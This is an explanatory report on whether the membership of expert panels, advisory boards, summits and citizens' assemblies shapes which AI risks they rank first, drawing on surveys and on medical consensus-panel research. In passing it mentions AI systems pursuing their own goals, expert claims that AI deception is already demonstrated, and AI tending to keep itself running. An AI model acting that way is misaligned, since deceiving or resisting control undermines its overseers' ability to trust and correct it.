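# Does the makeup of a deliberating body change which AI risks get prioritized?

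## What would it mean for a body's makeup to change its priorities?

No government or company has the staff or money to work on every possible harm from artificial intelligence (AI) at once, so they often ask a group of people which should come first. Ministers appoint scientists to a panel, a company invites outsiders to advise its directors, governments meet at a summit, or a public authority draws citizens by lot. Each group is a deliberating body, meaning that its members meet or exchange views in order to issue a judgment, a list or a recommendation. The body's makeup is its mix of members by discipline, employer, country, gender, lay or expert standing, and prior view. The question is whether that mix affects which AI risks the body treats as urgent, or whether any sensible group given the same task would have produced much the same list.

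### Four kinds of body

An expert panel consists of specialists who assess evidence and supply technical knowledge. A World Health Organization (WHO) background paper for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance gives the usual purposes as preparing a policy, developing recommendations or reaching a decision. *Gender Representation in Expert Advisory Bodies* (Holst, Christensen and Borgen, 2025) describes expert panels as often mixing academics with civil servants and representatives of interest groups. An advisory board serves a single organization, often a company, and may advise its managers for years. A summit brings ministers and invited guests together for a day or two and usually ends in a joint statement. The best-known series on AI began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

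In a citizens' assembly, by contrast, a broadly representative group weighs evidence, looks for common ground and writes detailed recommendations for a public authority, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. A civic lottery selects the members. The authority invites a very large number of people chosen by lot, and a second draw among those who volunteer produces a group that resembles the public. The OECD distinguishes this kind of deliberation from bargaining, in which people give up one thing to get another. Much of what happens at a summit is bargaining, so a risk can enter a summit's statement in exchange for a concession elsewhere, without anyone having judged it serious.

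Headcounts give only a rough picture of makeup. Holst and colleagues studied more than 1,500 Norwegian government commissions and found that women's share of seats had nearly reached parity by the 2010s. But few of the chairs were women, and few of the academic economists, whose discipline has unusual influence on Norwegian policy. Headcounts can also miss who has a vote. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman, 2006) reports that at NICE, the British agency that writes clinical guidelines, subject experts joined the discussion but could not vote.

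### Agenda, framing, ranking and action

If a country asked twelve people which AI risks it should deal with over the next three years, who those people were could affect four different outputs.

The agenda is the set of risks the body discusses. If none of the twelve members works on energy, the electricity that data centers consume may never come up. If one member is a power-grid engineer, the subject gets half an hour of discussion and a paragraph in the report.

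Framing is how the body describes a risk, including its cause, its victims and who should act. If the twelve considered fraud with cloned voices, bank security officers and consumer advocates would both list it, but the officers would describe a crime by organized gangs that banks and police should fight, while the advocates would describe a defective product that the makers of voice-cloning software should fix.

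A body's makeup could also change how it ranks the risks on its agenda by importance. A body with four virologists and a body with four employment lawyers might both discuss AI-aided bioweapons and biased hiring software but rank them in opposite order.

Even bodies that rank the risks identically can recommend different actions. Suppose two bodies agree that the top risk is people losing control of an AI system. The one with several engineers from AI companies proposes that developers test their own models, while the one with several former aviation regulators proposes that nobody release a model without a license.

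A body's makeup can change one of these outputs without changing the others, so it might affect the agenda but not the ranking. A study that gives respondents a finished list of risks cannot detect an effect on the agenda. A ranking by severity also doesn't determine what to do, because a moderate risk with a cheap remedy may deserve money before a terrible one that nobody knows how to reduce.

### The risks that compete for a place

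Most lists draw on the same few families of AI risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue built from 74 earlier frameworks, sorts most of 1,725 documented risks into 24 categories within seven domains. In plainer words, and cut a little differently, the main families are these:

- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to write malware, design weapons, run scams or spread propaganda.
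- Loss of control: people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, perhaps because it pursues goals its designers never intended.
- Discrimination: a system treats people worse because of race, gender or a similar trait, or works less well for some groups.
- False information: systems produce or spread falsehoods, and people act on them or lose a shared picture of the facts.
- Job loss: automation removes work or makes it worse, and inequality grows.
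- Concentration of power: whoever owns or controls the strongest systems gathers wealth and influence at the expense of everyone else.
- Environmental harm: data centers and chips consume energy and materials and add to carbon emissions.

Risk categories can overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who put the repository's 24 categories to 272 experts, note that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Merging the two categories may put one very large risk at the top of the list, while keeping them separate divides the concern between them. Whoever defines the categories beforehand therefore has some influence over the ranking.

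People in the field often divide risks more simply, into catastrophic risks and present harms. Catastrophic risks are possible harms on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of institutions, while present harms, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, are already occurring. This division does not follow the families neatly, so a member who keeps raising job losses may well have a catastrophe in mind. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Even assuming governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, their experts gave environmental harm a 12 percent chance of reaching that level within five years, and inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance.

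### Members, mandate and appointer

If two real bodies issue different lists, that is only weak evidence that their members made the difference. The appointer, meaning the person or institution that chose the members, has usually also written the mandate, the task and scope a body receives before it starts work, and often wants a certain result. For example, a minister worried about weapons will seat security specialists and ask them about weapons. Weapons will come first on their list, but might also have come first if the members had been quite different.

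The closest look at how this happens comes from Norway, where the government picks a commission's chair and members and writes its terms of reference, and the responsible ministry supplies the secretariat. Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, interviewed 26 academics and civil servants with experience of this system and coded the membership of 413 commissions. None of the civil servants could recall a minister interfering with a commission at work. The government exercised control earlier, for example by writing the mandate. One official summed up the finance ministry's approach as "the questions you ask determine the answers you get". Another said a health commission's mandate was "pretty explicit that we were supposed to propose cuts".

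The secretariat can also shape a body's priorities, though outsiders rarely see this. Ministry civil servants made up 10 percent of commission members but 63 percent of the secretaries, who usually do much of the writing. One academic told Hesstvedt and Christensen that the secretariat had rewritten a chapter between meetings, deleting points the members had agreed on and adding new ones. Such a report partly reflects the ministry's judgment as well as the members'.

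How often appointers pick allies is harder to establish. Hesstvedt and Christensen found that more than a fifth of academic seats went to academics who had served repeatedly, but only under governments of the same side, left or center-right. This measure is loose because an academic with just two appointments has a fair chance of getting both from the same side by luck. Forum and Hesstvedt (2025) provide better evidence in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*. They matched about 15,000 commission members against lists of election candidates and compared each party's representation in and out of government. Being in government made a party 6.8 percentage points more likely to have one of its people on a given commission. They also report that in 2025 Norway's Green Party nearly brought down the government over how one commission's terms of reference treated oil investment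 and climate change.

The same entanglement can also hide a real effect of membership. Appointers sometimes appoint opponents to share the blame or to ease a bill through parliament. Among Norwegian commissions with members from only one party, that party was in opposition almost half the time. An appointer might invite well-known critics for credibility and then give them a narrow question. The broad body would return a narrow list, and an observer would conclude that makeup makes no difference, even though it might have made a large difference under an open mandate.

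Reading a body's published mandate is of limited help, because those who commission the body may also direct it in private. The Institute for Government (2025), a British think tank, advises those who commission policy reviews to weigh outside credibility against internal control, get the terms of reference right, and also give clear direction in private discussions or correspondence. Future members can also help write their own mandate. The WHO had an advisory group draft the terms of reference for its planned panel on antimicrobial resistance and left that group's members free to join the panel later.

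Companies face fewer constraints than the federal government in choosing a board's first members. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes how the board of directors at Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, directly appointed the first members of its ethics board, while Meta used a special formation committee for its Oversight Board. American law tries to limit the appointer's influence over federal committees. The *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, as published by the General Services Administration, tells lawmakers who create a committee to require a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and to guard against inappropriate influence by the appointing authority. The appointer is still an interested party, however, and may be the President or an official of the agency concerned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory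 Committee Act (FACA)*.

### Which evidence can separate them

To isolate the effect of a body's members, we would need to know which risks the same body would have listed with different members but the same mandate, evidence and staff. We can't observe that directly, but some kinds of evidence approximate it much better than others.

Surveys of likely members are the least direct evidence. The study by Saeri and colleagues is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Nobody appointed the experts to seats, but the pool was still skewed, with 68 percent men and 79 percent from Europe or North America. About 45 percent worked at universities and 4 percent at frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A survey like this records the views people might bring to a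 meeting but cannot show what the group would do with them. The choice of question also matters. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity but eighth when experts named their top three concerns, though some of that gap may reflect who answered, because only people with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity.

Comparing subgroups within one panel removes much of the confounding, since all members have the same mandate, papers and chair. Fretheim and colleagues report that, in mixed medical panels, clinicians were more likely than other members to rate the procedures they perform as appropriate. It remains unknown whether a different balance of subgroups would have changed the panels' final texts.

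Parallel panels can be used to test whether a body's makeup changes its priorities. An organizer gives two differently composed groups the same question and evidence, then compares their conclusions. The method's weaknesses are practical: there are seldom more than a few panels, one forceful chair can sway a result, and members may take less care when no policy depends on the answer.

When a standing body's members are replaced, its decisions have real consequences and can be compared with its own earlier ones. But whoever replaces the members usually has a reason, and events in the meantime may also affect the body's priorities. Replacement is stronger evidence than parallel panels only if the mandate stays the same. If a new appointer changes the mandate along with the members, it is again unclear which change affected the priorities.

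Random assignment is the best way to separate the effect of a body's makeup from the preferences of whoever picks its members. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, in *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, studied 100,000 applications for professorships in Italy and Spain, judged by 8,000 randomly selected evaluators. Committees with more women did not promote more women. Female evaluators were not significantly more favorable to female candidates, and male evaluators became less favorable to them once a woman joined the committee. A survey of the evaluators beforehand would not have revealed the men's reaction, because it arose only when they served with a woman.

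No known experiment has randomly assigned members to a real AI governance body. Citizens' assemblies choose members by lottery, but the lottery aims for one broad mix of people, so there is no assembly with a different makeup for comparison. The closest AI experiment is a simulation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents, each representing an invented person, divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. They measured each person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted. The score was 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences across the four priorities, in percentage points. Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got 25 for each would score 80.

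The team randomized how the agents behaved, when they spoke and which AI model they ran on, so the results are more about how members act than about who is chosen as a member. Agents moved the budget further toward what the person they represented wanted when they wrote at greater length, cooperated less, stated their demands in numbers or spoke later in the round. Telling agents to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

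## Do different kinds of people rank AI risks differently?

Choosing one member over another can change which AI risks a body prioritizes only if the two would rank those risks differently. An appointer can use these differences to steer the body's priorities only if they correlate with something known beforehand, such as a candidate's profession, employer, gender or country. Researchers have asked several kinds of people the same questions about AI, so their answers can be compared.

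Groups can differ in how much they worry about AI risks but still rank those risks the same way. Suppose nurses rate fraud, bias and bioweapons at 5, 4 and 3 out of 5, while programmers rate them at 3, 2 and 1. The nurses are much more worried, but both groups rank the risks in the same order. Replacing programmers with nurses would make a body more worried, and perhaps keener to act, but wouldn't change its ranking.

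A gap between two groups' averages is also hard to interpret without knowing how much opinion varies within each group. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Suppose the two averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, and we pick one person at random from each group. The person from the more worried group will be the more worried of the two only about 56 percent of the time. If the averages are one and a half standard deviations apart, the figure rises to about 86 percent. An appointer could predict people's views fairly well from their group if the gap were that wide, but with the narrower gap it would be far better to ask them.

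### Disagreement among experts

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to get experts to rank AI risks. It ran in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says the experts included risk managers from financial firms, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected from it over the next five years.

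Assuming organizations take no further precautions, experts rated three risks highest, each with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems). Concentration of power follows at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Only 0.05 points separate the top five, so a slightly different set of experts could easily have ranked them in another order.

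The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8 percent, while 23.5 percent chose concentration of power and 22.1 percent chose large-scale disinformation. A committee of six drawn at random from these experts would have about a 15 percent chance of including no one who chose weapons and cyberattacks. So the choice of individuals could matter a good deal in a small body, even if no profession or country had a typical view.

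Overreliance, which covers both trusting AI systems too much and becoming emotionally dependent on them, ranked much higher among top concerns than by severity, perhaps partly because only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. The questions also differed, since only the severity question came with a scale. That scale defined each level of harm in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, civil rights and privacy. None covered loneliness, lost skills or attachment to a chatbot, so experts who feared those harms had no obvious place to count them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem larger, or that experts were weighing harms the scale did not fully capture. Comparing those 111 experts' severity ratings with their top-three choices would show how much each explanation contributes.

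In effect, a different panel rated each of the 24 risks in the severity ranking. The panel for environmental harm had 34 people, while the one for lack of transparency had 163. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may be especially worried about their own subject. The surprisingly high estimated chance of catastrophe from environmental harm could therefore be partly due to the makeup of a small group of specialists.

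The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for risks with no track record, such as dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and AI systems pursuing their own goals. For cybercrime, everyone can base their estimates on past losses. But some experts thought current designs made it implausible that AI systems would pursue their own goals, while others thought deceptive behavior had already been well demonstrated. A body's makeup probably has more influence on how it ranks risks with no track record, because evidence is less likely to bring its members to agreement.

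The experts agreed much more about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, the median expert held the developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible, and for most risks held governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly responsible. Some experts dissented, including one who compared AI to a knife and argued that at some point the user becomes more responsible than the manufacturer. But replacing a few of these experts with others from the same pool would probably change little about who the group thinks should act.

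### Profession and employer

Saeri and colleagues report how many experts came from each region, gender and type of employer, but the paper and its supplements don't compare how those groups rated the risks. The team has made its data public, so others may be able to do this. Comparing experts by employer would be difficult because only nine worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government. Comparing them by gender would be somewhat easier, but with 71 women and 184 men, the share naming weapons as a top concern would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

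A direct comparison of professions comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, though it covers views about catastrophic risks and not a full list. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded, a rate of about 10 percent. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The average answers to five of the statements were:

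| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff | Standard deviation, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.19 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.32 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.31 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 1.13 |
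| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 1.18 |

Academics and industry staff barely differ on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. The gap between them is a quarter of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points on the same question, or about 1.4 standard deviations. A randomly chosen safety researcher would take catastrophic risks more seriously than a randomly chosen academic about 84 percent of the time.

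However, Field's percentages imply only about eight safety researchers and 14 industry staff, and the averages for the safety researchers fit a group of seven. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship program during which Field ran the survey. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, even with seven people, but people from one program may not think like safety researchers elsewhere. The comparison is also partly circular, since many people go into AI safety because they take catastrophic risks seriously. An appointer who reserves seats for safety researchers is therefore largely selecting for that view.

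Field suggests that some skepticism stems from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. The less people knew about this idea, the more they tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation of -0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The causation may also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and opinions hardly changed. The warnings might have had more effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, though a few minutes' reading is a weak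 test.

Agreement that a risk deserves attention is also weak evidence of how highly people rank it. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent called those risks overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. These respondents would put catastrophic risks on a body's agenda but argue for ranking them fairly low.

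Experts' trust in AI companies also varies with where they work. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States. Of those at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. This difference is about whom to trust to handle a risk, so it would more likely affect which measures a deliberating body recommends than how it ranks the risks.

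### Experts and the public

McClain and colleagues also surveyed 5,410 American adults, in August 2024, and put many of the same questions to the experts between August and October. The overall difference in worry was very large. Among the public, 51 percent said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but only 15 percent of experts did. If the experts were simply calmer about everything, both groups might still rank their concerns in the same order. The shares who were extremely or very concerned about particular harms show that they don't:

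| Concern | US public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The public and the experts were both most concerned about inaccurate information. The public was almost equally worried about the other three risks, but the share of experts who were highly concerned was 30 percentage points higher for bias than for job loss. A change of members might affect how concerned a deliberating body is about job loss at the outset. About seven of twelve people drawn at random from the public would arrive highly concerned about it, compared with about three of twelve of the experts.

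It is hard to know whether experts worry less about jobs because they understand AI better or because they expect to benefit from it. About three-quarters of them thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. But more experts than members of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers over 20 years (62 percent versus 33 percent). An expert body might therefore discuss job losses in some occupations that a lay body would overlook, even while ranking job loss lower overall.

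The public was still uneasy about AI's effect on human relationships in June 2025, when about half of the 5,023 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

Before the release of ChatGPT, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with a different kind of question. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, they asked people which values AI systems should respect. They surveyed 743 members of the American public, chosen to match the census, 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and 175 AI practitioners. Removing people who failed attention checks left 516, 607 and 140 respectively. Each person chose the five most important values from a list of 12, then rated how important some of the values were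 for particular systems and said which should take priority when two conflicted.

Seventy-six percent of the public put safety in their top five values, and more than 60 percent chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers mostly agreed with the public. The practitioners chose safety and performance less often and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often, although they rated most values as less important than the public did. So in both 2022 and 2024, people who worked on AI were less concerned overall than the public but ranked fairness or bias relatively higher.

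The practitioners in the 2022 study were not representative. Of the 175, 156 answered an open call on Twitter, and 52 percent of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, twice the share among the public. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that political leaning accounts for about 27 percent of the difference in how practitioners and the public rated fairness. The experts surveyed for Pew came from a list of speakers and authors at 21 conferences, which is a better way to recruit, but the answers still represent only those who replied.

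### Gender, race and politics

Male AI experts are considerably more optimistic about AI than female experts. McClain and colleagues found that 63 percent of male experts and 36 percent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the general public, 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women expected this. The gap is 27 percentage points among experts and 10 among the public, so the balance of men and women may matter more on an expert panel than on a panel of citizens.

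Even a gap of 27 points leaves a lot of overlap. If we picked one male and one female expert at random, there would be a 46 percent chance that both were positive or neither was, a 40 percent chance that only the man was, and a 13 percent chance that only the woman was. Some of the gap may come from men and women working in different parts of the field, since the conferences ranged from technical research to ethics and social science. If so, replacing a male engineer with a female engineer might make less difference than these averages suggest.

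These figures describe general outlook, and people with different outlooks may still rank risks the same way. The 2022 study is more informative about ranking because its participants both rated values and chose between them. Women rated all seven values as more important than men did, by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. These gaps were about a fifth of a standard deviation, well within the variation among women and among men. But at least on these questions, women and men ranked the values in nearly the same order. When two values conflicted, they mostly made the same choices. Only one of the five conflicts showed a clear difference, with women more inclined to put safety above transparency.

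Black respondents also rated several values more highly, including safety, privacy and fairness, by up to a third of a standard deviation. Contrary to what Jakesch and colleagues expected, people who had experienced discrimination rated fairness no higher than others did and were no more likely to put it above performance. It is harder to say whether Black or Hispanic experts see AI risks differently from their colleagues. The Pew survey by McClain and colleagues included more than 1,000 experts, but too few were Black or Hispanic to report their views separately.

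Political leaning had a clearer effect on how participants ordered their priorities. Liberal-leaning participants were 10 percent more likely than conservatives to put fairness among their top five values, and 15.5 percent more likely to favor fairness when it conflicted with a system's performance. They also tended to rank fairness above privacy. A body balanced by gender and profession may still have a single political outlook, and for some risks that could affect the ranking more than the gender balance does.

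All of these differences were small compared with the effect of which AI system participants were asked about. Participants rated fairness 0.18 points lower for a system that recommends films than for one that screens loan applicants, more than twice the largest gap between demographic groups. The system, the participants' backgrounds and the sample they belonged to together explained only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in the ratings. A deliberating body's priorities could therefore depend more on which uses of AI it considers than on whether its members are chosen by gender or race.

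Worry may also affect who is considered for a seat. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analyzed British government surveys of about 9,200 adults from 2023 and 2024. About 21 percent of men and 15.5 percent of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. Among people who saw AI as a risk to mental health, the gap between men and women was nearly 17 points. Someone choosing members from among regular users would therefore find relatively few women with that concern. The surveys do not prove that worry keeps women from using AI, because the researchers could not follow the same people over time. Weekly use was also much less common in those years, so the pattern may have changed.

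### Country

None of these surveys can show whether people from different parts of the world would rank AI risks differently. Three covered only the United States, one covered only Britain, and Field did not compare countries. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts in 37 countries, but of the 211 who gave a region, 17 were in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa, which is too few to estimate African expert opinion with any statistical method.

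People outside the West are underrepresented in both this evidence and international AI governance. According to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Jakesch and colleagues expected people outside the West to disagree with the American public about AI's values even more sharply than American practitioners did, but they could not test this because all their data came from the United States.

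## Do panels with different members judge the same evidence differently?

The differences that surveys find might disappear once people join a panel, read the same evidence and hear each other's reasons. Medicine is the best place to check this, because researchers since the 1980s have repeatedly given groups of doctors the same studies and questions, then compared the answers of different kinds of doctor.

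### How an appropriateness panel works

Much of this research uses appropriateness panels, a method that comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles. Such a panel judges which patients should have a given operation or test. The procedure has six steps:

1. Research staff review the published studies and give every panelist the same summary.
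2. With advice from clinicians, the staff write a list of scenarios, each describing one type of patient. A scenario for heart surgery might be a 70-year-old with two narrowed arteries whose chest pain persists despite medication.
3. The organizers choose nine panelists from several specialties, so that none dominates. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* gives the usual split as five academics and four practicing clinicians.
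4. Each panelist privately rates every scenario from 1 to 9, where 1 means that the risks far outweigh the benefits and 9 means the opposite.
5. The panelists meet, see how everyone's ratings were spread, and discuss the scenarios.
6. Each panelist rates the scenarios again, still in private. Nobody has to agree with the others.

The result for each scenario depends on the median of the final ratings and on whether the panelists agree. Under the scoring rules in *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations for improving understanding*, a procedure is appropriate if the median is 6.5 or more and inappropriate if it is 3 or less. Nine panelists agree if no more than two of them rate outside the part of the scale (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median. If they don't agree, the procedure counts as uncertain. So three surgeons could prevent a nine-member panel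 from calling their operation inappropriate by rating it 4 or higher, even if the other six panelists rated it 1 or 2.

Panelists often still disagree at the end of a panel. Park and Fink reported in 1986 on three panels that rated six procedures. For all but one unusual procedure, the panelists agreed on 42 to 56 percent of the scenarios after discussion and clearly disagreed on 11 to 29 percent.

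### Doctors favor the treatments they know

In *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, Murphy, Black and colleagues (1998) reviewed 177 articles and concluded that medical specialty affects judgments of appropriateness more than any other background characteristic. Specialists tend to favor the treatments they know best. The reviewers classed this as a finding with clear research evidence and advised readers of a guideline to consider its authors' specialties.

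Hutchings and Raine (2006) extended the search to 2004 in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*. They found 22 studies that compared members within panels and 30 that compared whole panels. Doctors who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors did. People whose own work would be assessed against performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than outsiders were. Panelists from different countries sometimes disagreed, but in no consistent direction. The review found little general evidence on which characteristics matter, apart from specialty.

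Five of the studies compared panels from a single discipline with multidisciplinary panels, which have members from several professions or fields. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports that in all five, the multidisciplinary panel was more conservative, meaning slower to recommend the procedure. If makeup had no effect and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, all five would agree about one time in 16. We would also expect this direction, since a mixed panel has fewer seats for people who perform the procedure. We can't tell whether the mixed panels were more accurate, because there was no correct answer to compare them with.

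*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) examined a nine-member panel on abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's largest artery. It compared the final ratings of the three vascular surgeons, who operate on these bulges, with those of the other six members. Over 782 scenarios, the surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery at 5.1 on average and the others at 4.5. For the 221 scenarios where the panel also rated how necessary surgery was, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. The surgeons' ratings were also closer to the guidelines that vascular surgeons' own societies had issued.

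The panel's overall average for appropriateness was therefore 4.7. It would have been 4.9 with six surgeons and three other doctors, if each rated like their colleagues. The effect of such a small shift depends on how many scenarios have a median close to a boundary, because only those would move from "uncertain" to "appropriate" or out of "inappropriate".

We cannot tell from ratings like these whether surgeons expect better results from surgery or value those results more. McClellan and Brook (1992), in *Appropriateness of Care*, describe a way to separate the two. They asked experts who had already given overall ratings for carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a neck artery to prevent strokes, to estimate the probability of specific outcomes in 45 of the same scenarios. If two panelists give the same probabilities but different overall ratings, they probably disagree about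 values. Murphy and colleagues caution that estimating probabilities is harder for panelists and may not improve their judgments.

Performing a procedure may lead doctors to rate it more favorably, even compared with others in their specialty. Cardiologists who carried out invasive procedures rated coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, as more appropriate than other cardiologists did. But doctors who believe in a procedure are also more likely to take it up, which could explain the difference.

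In many of the older studies, researchers analyzed each doctor's ratings, which could number in the hundreds, as if every rating had come from a different doctor. This made differences look more certain than they were. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) corrected for this in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, a much larger experiment in England. They invited random samples of general practitioners (GPs) and mental health professionals from national lists. Fewer than one in ten accepted, and 346 people in 20 groups completed both rounds. Half the groups contained only GPs, and half were mixed. All of them rated four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain, across 64 scenarios.

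Before discussion, GPs rated cognitive behavioral therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, and behavioral therapy about 0.6 points lower. But they rated antidepressants and a short form of psychodynamic therapy about 0.3 points higher. A group's mix of members could therefore affect which treatment it ranks first. For example, if mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioral therapy one point above antidepressants, GPs would rate antidepressants about half a point above cognitive behavioral therapy.

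Yet Carpenter and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the ratings of GP-only groups and mixed groups. Any difference was likely to be small, because the two professions were only about 0.3 points apart on chronic fatigue when averaged over the four treatments, and about half the members of a mixed group were GPs. A researcher who compared only the groups' average ratings could easily miss a change in how they ranked the treatments. Age and sex had much smaller effects than profession, and Carpenter and colleagues thought these effects were unlikely to matter much in practice.

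Mammography guidelines show a similar pattern, though the cause is less clear. Experts have argued for decades over whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms to screen for breast cancer. According to *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening*, the US Preventive Services Task Force raised its recommended starting age from 40 to 50 in 2009, while the American Cancer Society chose 45 in 2015. Of 12 guidelines published between 2005 and 2011, eight recommended routine screening for women aged 40 to 49 at average risk and four did not. Radiologists, who read the scans, helped write five of the eight and none of the four. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 7 percent of the time. Primary care physicians made up 38 percent of authors on the guidelines that recommended routine screening and 90 percent on those that did not.

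However, the organizations that issue guidelines also choose who writes them, and one that already favors screening may look for radiologists. Specialty also doesn't explain the skeptical guidelines well. *Screening mammography beliefs and recommendations* found that gynecologists were the most likely to recommend mammograms to women in their forties, but that 84 percent of family physicians and 81 percent of internists also recommended them. A panel of randomly chosen family physicians would probably have endorsed routine screening. The primary care physicians who wrote the skeptical guidelines must have differed from most of their colleagues in some other way, or changed their minds when they reviewed the evidence.

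### Panels with the same makeup also disagree

Two panels with different makeups may disagree simply because their members are different people. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) studied how large such differences can be. They set up three nine-member panels on hysterectomy and three on coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart. For each procedure, they drew all three panels at random from the same list of nominated experts, with the same mix of specialties, and had each panel independently rate the same scenarios.

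Any two heart panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate in 94 to 96 percent of scenarios, and any two hysterectomy panels agreed in 70 to 88 percent. But panels that rarely call a procedure inappropriate will agree on most scenarios by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was only about 0.5 for both procedures. The heart panels agreed more on when surgery was necessary, with a kappa of 0.83.

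Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The share of procedures that counted as inappropriate was about twice as high for one panel as for another with the same makeup.

Murphy and colleagues concluded that the choice of individuals within a specialty would make little difference if the group was large enough. They called this a common-sense judgment, and it looks too optimistic for panels of nine. If an AI panel with many economists and another with many engineers issued different lists of risks, we would need to know how much two panels of economists differ before attributing the difference to discipline.

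### Financial ties on drug committees

Panelists also differ in their financial ties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Federal rules bar members from meetings that could affect their financial interests, according to Congress's auditing agency (GAO, 2026). But the FDA has granted waivers to members whose expertise it needed, so researchers can compare their votes with those of members without ties.

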